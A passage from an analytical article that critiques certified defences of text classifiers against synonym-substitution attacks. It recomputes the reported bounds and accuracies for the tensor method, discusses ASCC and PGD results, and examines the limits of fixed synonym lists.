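Training penalises the entries of both M and T. The convolutional version uses tanh because the more common ReLU is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature to penalise.

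Bouri and colleagues say that the tensor gives tighter guarantees, but their formula adds a non-negative term to the old bound, so the new bound can't be tighter. If every entry of T is 0.5 in the "film" example, the bound for "picture" rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The tensor could tighten the bound if the first term used the classifier's actual sensitivity at the given text instead of the worst case. With actual sensitivities of 0.2 and −0.1, that term would be 0.08 and the bound would be 0.17.

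The measured results need a similar correction because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, whereas the matrix results come from randomly chosen test texts. The last column below gives the tensor's reported score multiplied by its ordinary accuracy, which puts both methods on the same scale. All figures are percentages, and the attack is again the WordNet-based one.

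| Data set and encoder | Matrix, no attack | Matrix, attacked | Tensor, no attack | Tensor, attacked (as reported) | Tensor, attacked (all texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 64 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 86.1 | 76 |
| Yahoo Answers, convolutional | 72.8 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 88.6 | 56 |
| Yahoo Answers, BiLSTM | 73.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 88.0 | 58 |

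On the common scale, the tensor does worse than the matrix in every row. It also does worse on its headline result, 90.7 per cent for the convolutional model on Yahoo Answers under another attack. That figure is equivalent to about 57 per cent of all texts, compared with 67.3 per cent for the matrix.

Neither paper reports an attack after recalibration. A penalty on sensitivity may also make a classifier less confident, and low confidence too can hide from an attacker whether its changes to the text are working. When Raina and colleagues scaled down the label scores of a news classifier, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6 to 59.2 per cent, although the scaling did not change the label predicted for any given text.

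### What a defence reveals about where the decision is stored

Bouri and Saoud kept the word embeddings frozen, so all the improvement in their BiLSTM came from later layers. Those layers can evidently learn to react less to the difference between near-synonyms, but this doesn't show that the decision, or the brittleness, was originally there.

In the classifier without an encoder, for example, if "touching" has a lower polarity score than "moving", a developer can close the gap by bringing their embeddings together or by changing W so that the difference between them no longer affects the score. Either repair works, regardless of which part the developer considers at fault.

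A failed defence is just as hard to interpret. PGD applies its shifts to the embeddings, but the training that follows can adjust every layer. Its small gains on SST-2 show that tolerance to these shifts doesn't carry over to synonyms, but the embeddings could still be the source of the flipped predictions.

A more informative experiment would train separate copies of one undefended classifier on real synonym replacements, updating only the embeddings in the first, only the attention layers in the second and only the output layer in the third. Recalibrating each copy and attacking it afresh would then show which parts can remove the brittleness. Finding which part causes a given flip would still require patching values from the run on the original text into the run on the edited text.

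### The fixed list of synonyms

A proof of robustness covers only the replacements on its list. For each word, Bouri and Saoud list up to eight of its nearest neighbours in GloVe, within a fixed distance. They criticise other certified methods for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Their penalty can be used in training without a list, but proving that a given text is safe requires one, because the value of δ in the formula comes from the list. Neither bound covers edits that add or remove words.

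Results for ASCC, a defence that trains on mixtures of a word's listed synonyms, vary widely between settings. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, it raised a BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDB under the WordNet attack from 0.2 to 74.2 per cent. When Raina and colleagues used it to train DeBERTa on short film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 15.1 per cent, slightly below the undefended model's 17.8. The two experiments used different models, texts and replacement words, so the synonym list may explain only part of the difference.

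A longer list would cover more attacks but also include more words that aren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee found hardly any true synonyms among a word's nearest neighbours, even in TextFooler's adjusted vectors, and GloVe's vectors aren't adjusted to keep "good" away from "bad". If the list allows "bad" as a replacement for "good", a classifier can be certified on "a good film" only if it gives "a bad film" the same label.
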